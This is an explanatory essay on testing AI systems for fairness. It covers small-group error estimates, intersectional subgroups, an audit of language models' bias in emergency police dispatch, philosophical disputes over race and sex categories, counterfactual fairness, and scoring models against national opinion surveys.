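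The models' performance differed between groups for several reasons. For admission and for death or intensive care, a group's size was not significantly related to how well the models worked for it. How often the outcome occurred in the group mattered more. Brazilians were admitted less often than other White patients, so the model underestimated their risk, missing more of those who did need admission and raising fewer false alarms. But frequency does not explain all of the differences, because AUROC also varied between groups and does not depend on how common an outcome is. The same symptoms, and the same urgency score from nurses on arrival, predicted different outcomes in different fine-grained groups.

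Even the fine scheme gave more detail for only some patients. In 92% of visits by White patients, the patient gave only the coarse category, as did the patient in 83% of visits by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. The team treated patients who gave only a coarse category as separate fine groups, so the 26 groups include a "White" group with 117,000 patients and a "Portuguese" group with 586. The results can't show any differences within that White group.

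People who volunteer a narrower answer may also differ from those who do not. Black patients who named a more specific group had fewer other illnesses than other Black patients, perhaps because more of them were immigrants. The records had no separate field for ethnicity, so Mateo, the Black Dominican imagined earlier, would have had to choose between "Dominican", under Hispanic/Latino, and "Caribbean", under Black.

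The largest gaps may not fall between the categories that a hospital records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger gaps in groups that an algorithm discovered in the data than in the recorded groups.

### What finer groups cost

It might seem that testers should always use the finest groups they can get. The difficulty is that an error rate measured in a sample is only an estimate, and its standard error, roughly how far it tends to be from the true rate, is

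$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a rate $p$ and a group of $n$ people. With a miss rate of 20% in a group of 50, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The true rate could then plausibly be anything from 9% to 31%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many people.

For a miss rate, $n$ is the number of people who should have been flagged, which can be a small part of the group. Cuban patients made 779 visits in the Boston data. If the average rate of 3% of those visits led to a return within 72 hours, any estimate of a score's miss rate for Cuban patients would be based on about 23 cases.

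In the worked example, 200 people were enough to show that the system works badly for Y2. With a tenth of the data, the tester would see 8 misses among 20 people. The miss rate would still be 40%, but the plausible range would run from 19% to 61%, and the tester could not rule out that the system works as well for Y2 as for everyone else.

More groups also mean more tests. If a system treated all 26 groups identically, a tester using the usual 5% threshold would still expect about one false finding. A stricter threshold avoids this, but makes real differences harder to detect.

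Groups get much smaller when testers combine several categories, such as race, age and gender. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 were 80 or older, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Combining four racial groups, four age bands and two genders gave 32 subgroups, and nearly half of them had fewer than 25 people.

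That is a modest scheme. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a European one with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. It has

$$2^3\times 3\times 9\times 12=2{,}592$$

cells, before anyone adds age. Spread evenly, 5,000 people would put about two in each.

In very small groups, even the most extreme result may prove nothing. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated where this limit lies for selection rates. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it has to reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, every one of them rejected. (At that rate, a system that ignored the group entirely would still reject all 35 about one time in forty.)

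### Estimating fairness in small groups

One way to handle noisy figures for small groups is to give those groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so that a system cannot fail because of a noisy figure for one tiny group. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness tests are often meant to protect. If the weighted gap is allowed to reach 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because a system could be wrong about every member and still pass. A company could also keep passing by collecting less data on a minority. This objection seems decisive if the test is meant to certify that a system is fair to everyone.

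They propose asking whether the system works well enough for each group, and stating openly who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the required accuracy is 70%, and the system is right for 65% of a group of 50 people. Their formula gives a plausible range of roughly 54% to 76%. Their "optimist" presumes the system fair until the evidence shows otherwise, and passes it because the top of the range is above 70%. Their "pessimist" presumes the opposite and fails it because the bottom is below 70%. Both would fail it for a group of 1,000 with the same accuracy. The optimist's rule therefore still protects large groups better than small ones, while the pessimist's rule would be very hard to satisfy with 2,592 cells.

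Ferrara and colleagues adapt the test to the size of the group. If there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, they use the ordinary large-sample formula. Otherwise they simulate many possible values of the gap that fit the data, and report a violation only if the central 95% of those values exclude zero. This prevents false confidence, but the result for many small groups will be inconclusive.

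To get a more useful answer, a tester can borrow information from other groups. In its simplest form, known as shrinkage, this means pulling each group's raw rate $Z_g$ towards the overall rate $\mu$:

$$\hat{\mu}_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g-\mu).$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the standard error for the group and $\tau$ is the typical spread of the true rates between groups. Smaller groups have a larger $\sigma_g$, so their estimates are pulled more strongly toward the overall rate. For example, Y2 has a raw miss rate of 40%, against 20% overall. If $\tau$ is 5 points, the estimate for Y2 is about 34% with 200 people and about 23% with 20 people.

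Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression in which a group's rate can depend on its race, age band, gender and medical history, and also on its exact combination of race, age and gender. A penalty limits the use of terms that don't improve the predictions. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can thus draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people of that age. In repeated samples from 73,988 hospital admissions, this method's estimates were much closer to the true rates than those calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods did about as well.

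These methods are more accurate on average because they assume that groups resemble each other. If a system fails Hispanic women over 80 in a way that it doesn't fail Hispanic people, women or old people in general, and the data include only six such women, the method will probably smooth the failure away. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in miss rates across their groups, but concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the rates were equal.

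Another approach, described in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023), uses data from outside the test. In earlier work on a model that helped decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer, the same researchers had divided patients into white, Black and "all other races". They say the third group was of little use because it combined Asian and American Indian patients. Their newer method uses other records from the same health system, which need not contain predictions or outcomes, to learn how group membership relates to patients' other characteristics. It combines this with the overall error rate and can then produce estimates for the separate groups.

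The method assumes that a patient's group adds no information about their risk once we know their other characteristics. Movva and colleagues found the opposite in Boston, where the same symptoms meant different risks for different fine-grained groups. Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations in which their estimates held up when the assumption was false, so the conflict may not invalidate the method. Still, a method for studying small groups can depend on a similarity between them that at least some of them lack.

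### Kong's objection to crossing attributes

Kong, a philosopher, thinks that better statistics would not fix the underlying problem. Most computer scientists take "intersectional" fairness to mean equal rates across every combination of attributes, such as race and gender. The word comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who used it for the way racism and sexism combine in the lives of Black women. On Kong's view, a table of crossed attributes leaves out the racism and sexism. (Whether race is an attribute of a person at all is a further dispute.)

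Kong uses face recognition as an example. The 2018 face-analysis study mentioned earlier found that commercial systems made errors on 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and on less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Equalising those rates would not explain why the training images contained so few Black women, or change how companies collect images and whom they hire. Kong calls the groups "Black women" and "white men", but the study sorted faces by skin type. Even while criticising categories, Kong replaces skin type with race without saying so.

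Kong argues that testers face a dilemma. If they demand equal rates for every possible subgroup, they have to keep dividing people into smaller groups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, many with nobody in them. If testers stop earlier, they have to choose which groups count, and the choice can look as arbitrary as testing race and gender separately did. Kearns and colleagues stop at groups large enough to analyse. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the very discrimination the test is meant to find. A scheme can also leave a group out altogether. An airport scanner that offers its operator only "male" and "female" produces no error rate for nonbinary people.

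Suppose a hiring system disfavours Asian men who are American citizens and went to university on the West Coast, because few such men have done well at the company. No statistical test can settle whether they should count as a protected group or whether the pattern is a coincidence. Considering only legally protected attributes would settle it, but Kong points out that the law has been slow to recognise some attributes, such as sexual orientation.

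The dilemma shows that the choice of groups needs a moral or political reason, but it does not show that every choice is arbitrary. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, a characteristic matters when it shapes people's chances across many areas of life. This is a reason to test race before alma mater, though people will disagree about the cases in between.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy programme, equal rates might admit ten of the men and one of the women. Kong argues that a fair programme might admit two or all three of the women, given how few Black women the field has trained. The dilemma doesn't depend on that conclusion, or on any other view of what groups are owed. Combining attributes is still useful for finding problems. Kong calls it a step forward, and the face recognition study could not have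 found its largest gap without it.

### Which axis?

A tester has to choose which axes to test before deciding how finely to divide each one. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, show how much the result can depend on that choice. They gave eleven language models transcripts of emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail. For religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. For race, one described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. For gender, one version had a woman where the other had a man.

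The researchers ran every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for 19,800 answers in total. The average change in priority, ignoring its direction, was 0.193 for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Nearly all of the change came from ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering near a monument. When the caller described violence in progress, the models gave the same priority regardless of who was involved.

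The averages hide large differences between models, four of which are in this table.

| Model | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

A police force choosing between Claude and UI-TARS would prefer Claude if it tested only race, and UI-TARS if it tested only gender or only religion. The results also varied by language, with the effect of gender about twice as large in Mandarin as in English and the effect of race about half as large.

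Guey and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are more prejudiced about religion than about race. Developers may have trained their models harder to ignore explicit mentions of race, or a headscarf may be a stronger signal than the words "Black man". Signs of Islam also raised the priority of a call about a bag left in a subway station but, on average, lowered the priority of the call about the man near the monument, mostly because of a few models. The priority Claude gave that second call fell by 1.7 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin, which accounts for much of its high score on religion.

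Each axis in the audit also contained very few groups. "Race" meant Black men compared with men of unstated race, and "religion" meant Islam. The team's list of Islamic dress was the turban, the hijab and the kufi, a brimless cap. Many people who wear turbans are Sikhs. If Harpreet wore one, the team would count a model's response to it as a response to Muslims.

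## Can race and sex be captured by fixed categories?

The tests described so far treat race and sex as recorded facts about a person, like blood type. The record may be wrong or too coarse, but the testers assume that there is a right answer. Several philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists think this misdescribes race and sex. If they are right, adding more groups will not solve the problem, and some common fairness tests do not measure what the people who run them think they measure.

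### An attribute or a relation?

Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is really a relation between people that institutions create and maintain. On this view, race is like being a landlord, which depends on tenants, leases and property law and can't be detected by examining someone's body. People are Black or white because of how laws, employers and police have sorted them, and the sorting could have gone differently. Hanna and colleagues still think researchers must keep measuring race, because it has real power over people's lives.

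They object that group fairness formulas treat groups as interchangeable. A formula for equal error rates stays the same if we swap "Black" and "white", so it doesn't reflect which group has the worse history or the weaker position. They would rather study racism than race. They cite a survey of 13 American jurisdictions by Rashida Richardson and colleagues, which found that in nine of them, predictive policing software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That is a good reason to distrust the software even before comparing error rates. But investigators often need records of race to show that policing is biased, so racial categories are still used at an earlier stage.

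Hanna and colleagues also argue that "race" covers several measurements, which can differ for the same person. This table adapts a list they took from the sociologist Wendy Roth and adds a possible result for Mateo, the imaginary Black Dominican.

| Measurement | Suited to studying | Mateo, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in the person's own words | Voting, social networks | "Dominican" |
| Boxes the person ticks on a form | Population change, rates of disease | Hispanic or Latino, and Black |
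| Other people's judgement on sight | Racial profiling | Black |
| Other people's judgement from a name or accent | Discrimination at work and in housing | Hispanic |
| What the person believes others see | Perceived discrimination | Black |
| Physical features | Discrimination, differences in income | A reading on a skin-colour scale |

Self-identification is the preferred method under the American standard, but it is not the best choice for every purpose. Researchers studying police stops need to know how the officer saw the person stopped, and Mateo's census form would not show this.

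Researchers do not always know which measurement they have. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The report started probably the best-known dispute in the field. ProPublica got the defendants' races from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of its journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people. Officers could have asked the defendants, copied a state record or judged by eye.

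### Four sets of labels for the same faces

People's judgements of race by sight also vary. Developers of face recognition use datasets of photographs labelled by race to check that their systems work for everyone, and annotators usually assign the labels by looking at the faces. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four such datasets that all use the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. They trained one classifier on each dataset, so that it learned how that dataset's annotators assigned labels, and then had all four classify the same faces.

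The datasets had much in common. On unseen faces from its own dataset, each classifier matched the annotators for 81% to 93% of faces. On the other three datasets, the average match was 72% to 81%. Khan and Fu then measured how much the four classifiers agreed with each other, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two groups for each label.

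| Label | Average agreement across the datasets | Agreement on two ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian 0.89, Ethiopian 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean 0.96, Filipino 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali 0.70, Balochi 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic 0.94, Sardinian 0.49 |

Khan and Fu suspect that the label "Black" is consistent across all four datasets because they contain a narrow range of Black faces and so share a stereotype, not because it is the best-defined label. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so if the photographs came largely from the United States, the classifiers would have been trained on few East African faces. The low score for Ethiopians fits this explanation.

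The disagreement also tends to be concentrated among particular people. Two of the datasets have several photographs of each person, and some people received conflicting labels in many of their photographs while others almost never did. A person whose labels often conflict might count towards a system's accuracy for White people in one dataset and for South Asians in another.

Khan and Fu think the datasets apply conflicting rules, because classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset usually agreed with each other more than the four classifiers trained on full datasets did, despite having less to learn from. This evidence is shaky, since photographs from one source also resemble each other in style and subject, which could produce the same pattern. One of the four datasets did not show the pattern, and the ethnic samples had only 27 to 49 faces each. Under either explanation, a developer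 who closes a gap for "South Asian" faces on one dataset cannot assume that the improvement will carry over to another.

### The dilemma of Benthall and Haynes

Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that racial categories are unequal by construction. Better annotation could make the labels more consistent, but it would not address this problem. In their account of the United States, people created "Black" and "white" as ranks, and the ranking is still part of what the words mean. They describe a cycle in which institutions assign people to races, and segregation then separates them in housing, schools and work. The separated groups have different opportunities, and the resulting differences become the basis for sorting people by race again.

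The designer of a system that allocates loans or jobs therefore faces a dilemma. If the system ignores race, it will learn the existing inequality from other data, as COMPAS apparently did without having race as an input. But Benthall and Haynes write that "There is nothing fair about racial categories," so in their view even a system that uses these categories to equalise its results depends on a classification that is itself unfair.

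Facebook guessed its users' "ethnic affinity" from their activity and let advertisers target people by it, so landlords could hide housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Facebook withdrew the feature after ProPublica exposed the practice. Other researchers then showed that advertisers could still discriminate without it.

For someone who only wants to test a system, ignoring race seems worse than using racial categories. Ignoring race can cause large, measurable harm, as it did to the Black patients whom the American hospital tool overlooked. To argue that using categories in a fairness test is also harmful, Benthall and Haynes rely on history, such as the way civil rights law adopted the categories of segregation. They do not show a case in which such a test made inequality worse. Their argument is also mainly about Black and white Americans, and it is less obvious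 that "Korean" and "Japanese" rank people in the same way.

They recommend that developers attach a note to every racial label saying who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, which would ease the dilemma. Such a note would have answered the question about the Florida records. They also propose replacing races with groups that an algorithm finds by looking for segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway, and that groups based on where people live may be of little use for studying courts or employment.

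### Berkeley and the meaning of "sex"

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticises attempts to isolate the effect of sex on a decision. Its main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but individual departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher rate. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

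Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a standard method for analysing causes with diagrams, represents the case with three variables: sex ($S$), department ($D$) and admission ($A$). One arrow runs from sex to department, another from department to admission, and a third from sex straight to admission. In equations,

$$D=f(S),\qquad A=g(S,D).$$

An applicant's sex influences the choice of department, and both influence the university's decision. Pearl treats the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. One way to measure it is to imagine that everyone applies to the same department, say mathematics, and to compare the admission rate if all of them report being male with the rate if all of them report being female:

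$$P(A=1\mid do(S=\text{male}),\,do(D=\text{maths}))-P(A=1\mid do(S=\text{female}),\,do(D=\text{maths})).$$

Here $do$ means that the analyst sets a value instead of observing it.

The calculation relies on *modularity*, the assumption that each equation represents a separate mechanism, so that an analyst can change one without changing the others. If we change $f$ so that women and men choose the same departments, $g$ must stay the same.

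Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would, because they think the pattern of choices is part of what sex is as a social status. They distinguish causing something from constituting it. A rock causes a window to break, and the two exist independently. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, which is no longer water if we take one of them away. Religion is an easier social case, since Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are parts of Catholicism. It therefore makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from all such things. Yet in a modular diagram we could send every Catholic to a Jewish service on Saturdays, and "Catholic" would keep all its other effects.

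They say the same of sex. Mathematics is "a male-y thing" in that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. If that changed everywhere, being a woman would mean something different, and an admissions committee might well respond to it differently. If so, many of the things treated as effects of sex are part of what sex is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with an argument about why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it does not seem wrong in the way that rejecting women does. If society had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, rejecting them would look much more like sex discrimination. So when analysts remove such social patterns to find the effect of "sex on its own", they remove the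 reason for studying that effect.

The earlobe example is persuasive about why sex needs special protection, but it is a weaker argument that an analyst cannot vary the sex on an application form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher could tell an official that a particular candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the result. Doing so would not change what Catholicism is. Their objection is much stronger against imagined changes to a whole society, and against treating an experiment's result as the effect of a status in general. They are also right that a direct effect of zero would not settle whether Berkeley was fair. Someone could still object, for example, that the university offered too few places in the subjects women chose.

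### If Nora had not been Latina

Some researchers put a similar counterfactual into the definition of fairness. Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Let $A$ now stand for the protected attribute, $X$ for the other recorded facts and $U$ for background factors that the attribute does not influence. The prediction $\hat{Y}$ is fair if

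$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

for every result $y$ and every other group $a'$. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and recalculating everything that depends on it in the model.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university has rejected. Would it have admitted her if she had not been Latina? We could imagine the same application under a different surname, Nora as the daughter of white parents in the same town, or a society in which nobody cared who was Latina. The university might admit Nora in one of these cases and reject her in another.

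According to one well-known philosophical theory, we can work out what would have happened if Nora were not Latina by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that similarity is too vague to tell us which worlds those are. Similarity can cause trouble even where no social category is involved. For example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, even though a world with a nuclear holocaust is very unlike ours.

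They also argue that the test requires an untenable view of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct that we keep in order to describe and fight injustice, they doubt that anyone can vary it apart from that purpose. That leaves race as a biological trait, a view they call scientifically outdated. This argument seems too quick, because someone who thinks there are no witches can still ask whether a woman would have escaped hanging if her neighbours had not believed she was one.

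Their practical advice is sounder. Before running such a test, developers should state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Defenders of causal tests can point to an experiment that seems to work. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or white. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Such experiments are called *audit studies*. The usual question in research on discrimination, as given in the National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination*, is what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white. But the economists changed only the name, and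 defenders of such studies disagree about why this tells us anything about race.

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that such studies vary the employer's *perception* of race. This suits the experiment because employers act on what they believe about an applicant, and nobody has to imagine how her life would have gone if she were of another race. But *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) shows that perceived race cannot replace race in a model that includes the applicant's qualifications. Earlier discrimination may have denied her a good education, and this employer's perception did not cause that.

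Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a different objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). They accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but argue that every test needs a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is fair. The name "Jamal" may suggest something about an applicant's neighbourhood or income as well as race. Researchers have to decide whether to remove those associations or count them as part of how employers see Black people, and they cannot settle this from the data. The "White" names that led GPT-4o mini to invent so many Jewish people raise a similar question.

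Another reply treats race as a collection of features, some of which researchers can vary separately. Wasow and Sen (2025) call this *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. This approach encourages researchers to claim only what they measured, such as the effect of a name or a skin tone. But Weinberger objects that it does not explain why the researcher replaces "Jamal" with "Greg" rather than some other name. The choice makes sense only because names carry information about race. The features may not be separable either. An employer might interpret a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, differently if the applicant seemed to be white.

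In Weinberger's own account, the experimenter changes a *signal* of race. An applicant's race influences the name on the résumé, and the name influences the employer. The experimenter replaces that name with one the applicant might plausibly have had if white. The test works only if employers recognise the signal, so Bertrand and Mullainathan first surveyed people about the names. They rejected Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. The account also covers a 2006 study that compared traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark.

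Kohler-Hausmann describes an imaginary society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. An anthropologist who measured only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees, but thinks putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people defer to Royals.

The test cannot show whether the deference is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, so no counterfactual can detect it without a moral theory. Weinberger concedes that this is true of some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman married to a man, but not if we compare him with a woman married to a woman. We have to decide what protection against sex discrimination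 is for before we can choose the comparison.

The signal account seems to best describe most counterfactual tests of AI, where testers usually change a word or a name. It also limits what testers can conclude. The police dispatch audit measured how models responded to the phrase "Black man", but the models might respond differently to a name or a dialect.

Weinberger acknowledges that if racial discrimination requires an accurate signal, a white applicant whom an employer rejects in the mistaken belief that he is Black has not suffered racial discrimination. Many people will find this hard to accept. Under the same requirement, Harpreet would not have suffered anti-Muslim discrimination if a system mistook a Sikh turban for Muslim dress and responded badly.

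Mossé and colleagues try to keep race in the analysis by using two models at different levels. They think race is related to appearance, ancestry and social position as red is related to crimson. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Nobody needs to change the red while keeping the crimson, since red is just a broader description of the same colour. Modularity becomes a problem only if the analyst puts race and its constituents in the same diagram.

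For this to work, every way of changing the broad category must have roughly the same effect. In the résumé study, this means that

$$P(\text{callback}\mid do(\text{race}_1))-P(\text{callback}\mid do(\text{race}_2))$$

must equal

$$P(\text{callback}\mid do(\text{résumé}_1))-P(\text{callback}\mid do(\text{résumé}_2)),$$

where the two résumés differ only in the name. That may often be false. An employer who ignores names might still react to an accent or a university, and then there is no single effect of race to measure. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate matches and accept that people will disagree about what belongs in the category. Their reply does answer the claim that causal models cannot represent a socially constructed group. But an analyst who uses it has to write down what race consists of, and that is much of what the critics wanted.

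### People whom the lists fit badly

All these counterfactuals move a person from one group to another, but some people's starting group is unclear. Khan and Fu's claim that racial categories will always be unable to express multiracial people is true of the datasets they studied, which give each face one label, but it is too strong in general. People can now choose more than one race on the American census, a change that Benthall and Haynes attribute partly to pressure from interracial parents.

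Letting people tick several boxes solves the problem of recording, but a tester who compares Black and white people still has to decide where to count someone with a parent from each group. A separate "mixed" group may combine people with little in common, such as a woman with one Black and one white parent and a man with one Korean and one Mexican parent. If four face classifiers disagree about the woman's race, the agreement score counts this as inconsistency, even though "Black" and "White" may both be true of her. It is also hard to say what would have to change for her to "have been white".

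Lists of sexes raise a similar problem for nonbinary people, who do not identify simply as women or men. In the simplified Berkeley example, $S$ has two values, and neither fits a nonbinary applicant. A third value would record the applicant's answer, but an analyst would still have to choose whether to compare the applicant with men, women or both. Physical features do not always determine which value applies, because some people are intersex, meaning that their features do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Mossé and colleagues note that how intersex people are classified depends partly on the society.

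A constructivist definition can misclassify people too. Mossé and colleagues quote the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates because of real or imagined bodily signs of a female role in reproduction. Read literally, it classifies as a woman any nonbinary person whom society treats this way, whatever that person says about their own gender, and it excludes any woman who has escaped subordination.

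Recording how people identify separately from how others perceive them, as Hanna and colleagues do for race, works better than using a single column for "sex", which can hold only one of these answers. A test for bias in hiring needs to record how employers perceive applicants, because an employer may take a nonbinary applicant for a woman and reject the applicant for that reason. If a chatbot keeps calling the same person "she", a tester can find the mistake only by asking people how they identify.

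## Is a country a sound unit for asking whose values a model shares?

Most studies of value alignment compare a model's answers with those of national populations, and few start from race or sex. Researchers use countries because international surveys already publish their results that way and because nationality seems more clear-cut than race. But they still have to decide which places count as countries, and whether the people in each have enough in common for a national average to mean much.

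### Scoring a model against a population

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with people's answers. Of these, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has run seven rounds since 1981. Many later studies use the World Values Survey directly.

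The team put the questions to a model made by Anthropic. For each question $q$, let $P_m(q)$ be the probabilities that model $m$ gives to the possible answers, and $P_c(q)$ the shares of respondents in country $c$ who chose each one. The alignment score is the average similarity over $n$ questions:

$$S_{mc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left[1-d\big(P_m(q),P_c(q)\big)\right].$$

Here $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, we take the midpoint $M$ between two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$, and measure how far each lies from it:

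$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

One question gave people a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The similarities below are calculated as if everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy, which ignores people who gave no answer.

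| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The model's most frequent answer matches the American majority's, but it still scores only 0.55 because four in ten Americans chose an answer that it almost never gives. To score well, a model has to give each answer about as often as people in the country do.

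Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because its training text and human feedback were mostly in English. They also acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement within a country. A country where every town is evenly split between democracy and the economy gets the same score as one where the north unanimously chooses democracy and the south unanimously chooses the economy.

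In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested eight newer models on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 "countries and regions". Their distance measure accounts for the order of the options, so "agree" is closer to "agree strongly" than to "disagree". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar, and was not especially close to China.

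Some countries are easier to match than others, so Liu and colleagues also scored the worldwide average of human opinion against each country. DeepSeek-R1 had high scores for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the worldwide average scored even higher for all three. A high score can mean just that a country's opinions are close to the worldwide average.

The results of the two studies differ on whether language is a good proxy for nationality. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model their questions in Russian, its answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion. Liu and colleagues found that using the country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They used newer models and the survey's official translations, and they chose only countries where everyone had answered in one language. In Singapore, where people could answer in Chinese, English or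 Malay, the national result does not represent the speakers of any one language.

### Which places count as countries

A researcher who uses the ISO country codes instead of the list of UN members will include dozens of extra places. The copy of the ISO list in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) includes Greenland and Guam, which have their own populations but are not UN members.

Two audits from 2026 used different lists of countries. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) examined which countries' people appear in datasets for language research. Its list had 197 places: the UN members, the two UN observer states, Taiwan and Kosovo. Only 18.2% of its 13,462 dataset records had explicit evidence of a country, and 39 of the 197 places had no such record. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which looks for countries in image captions, built its list from ISO-style records.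 That list includes Greenland and the *AtlasNLP* list doesn't, so only the second audit can find that Greenland is missing from the data.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) reproduces the World Values Survey's own list of places, which includes Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao and Puerto Rico and separates Northern Ireland from Great Britain. Northern Ireland was among the six places that DeepSeek-R1 matched best. The ranking treats Northern Ireland and China as one unit each and gives no score for the United Kingdom as a whole.

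Researchers sometimes try to keep politics out of their choice of countries. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) includes Palestine and Taiwan and explains that the aim was coverage, "not … a political position on sovereignty". The explanation is useful, but some readers will object whether a list includes Taiwan or leaves it out.

Territorial disputes sometimes affect a model's score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, took its answers from the database Wikidata. Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it, and listed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine. The researchers recognized that a model could reasonably answer differently. They dropped the question about the cay but were otherwise willing to accept Wikidata's answers.

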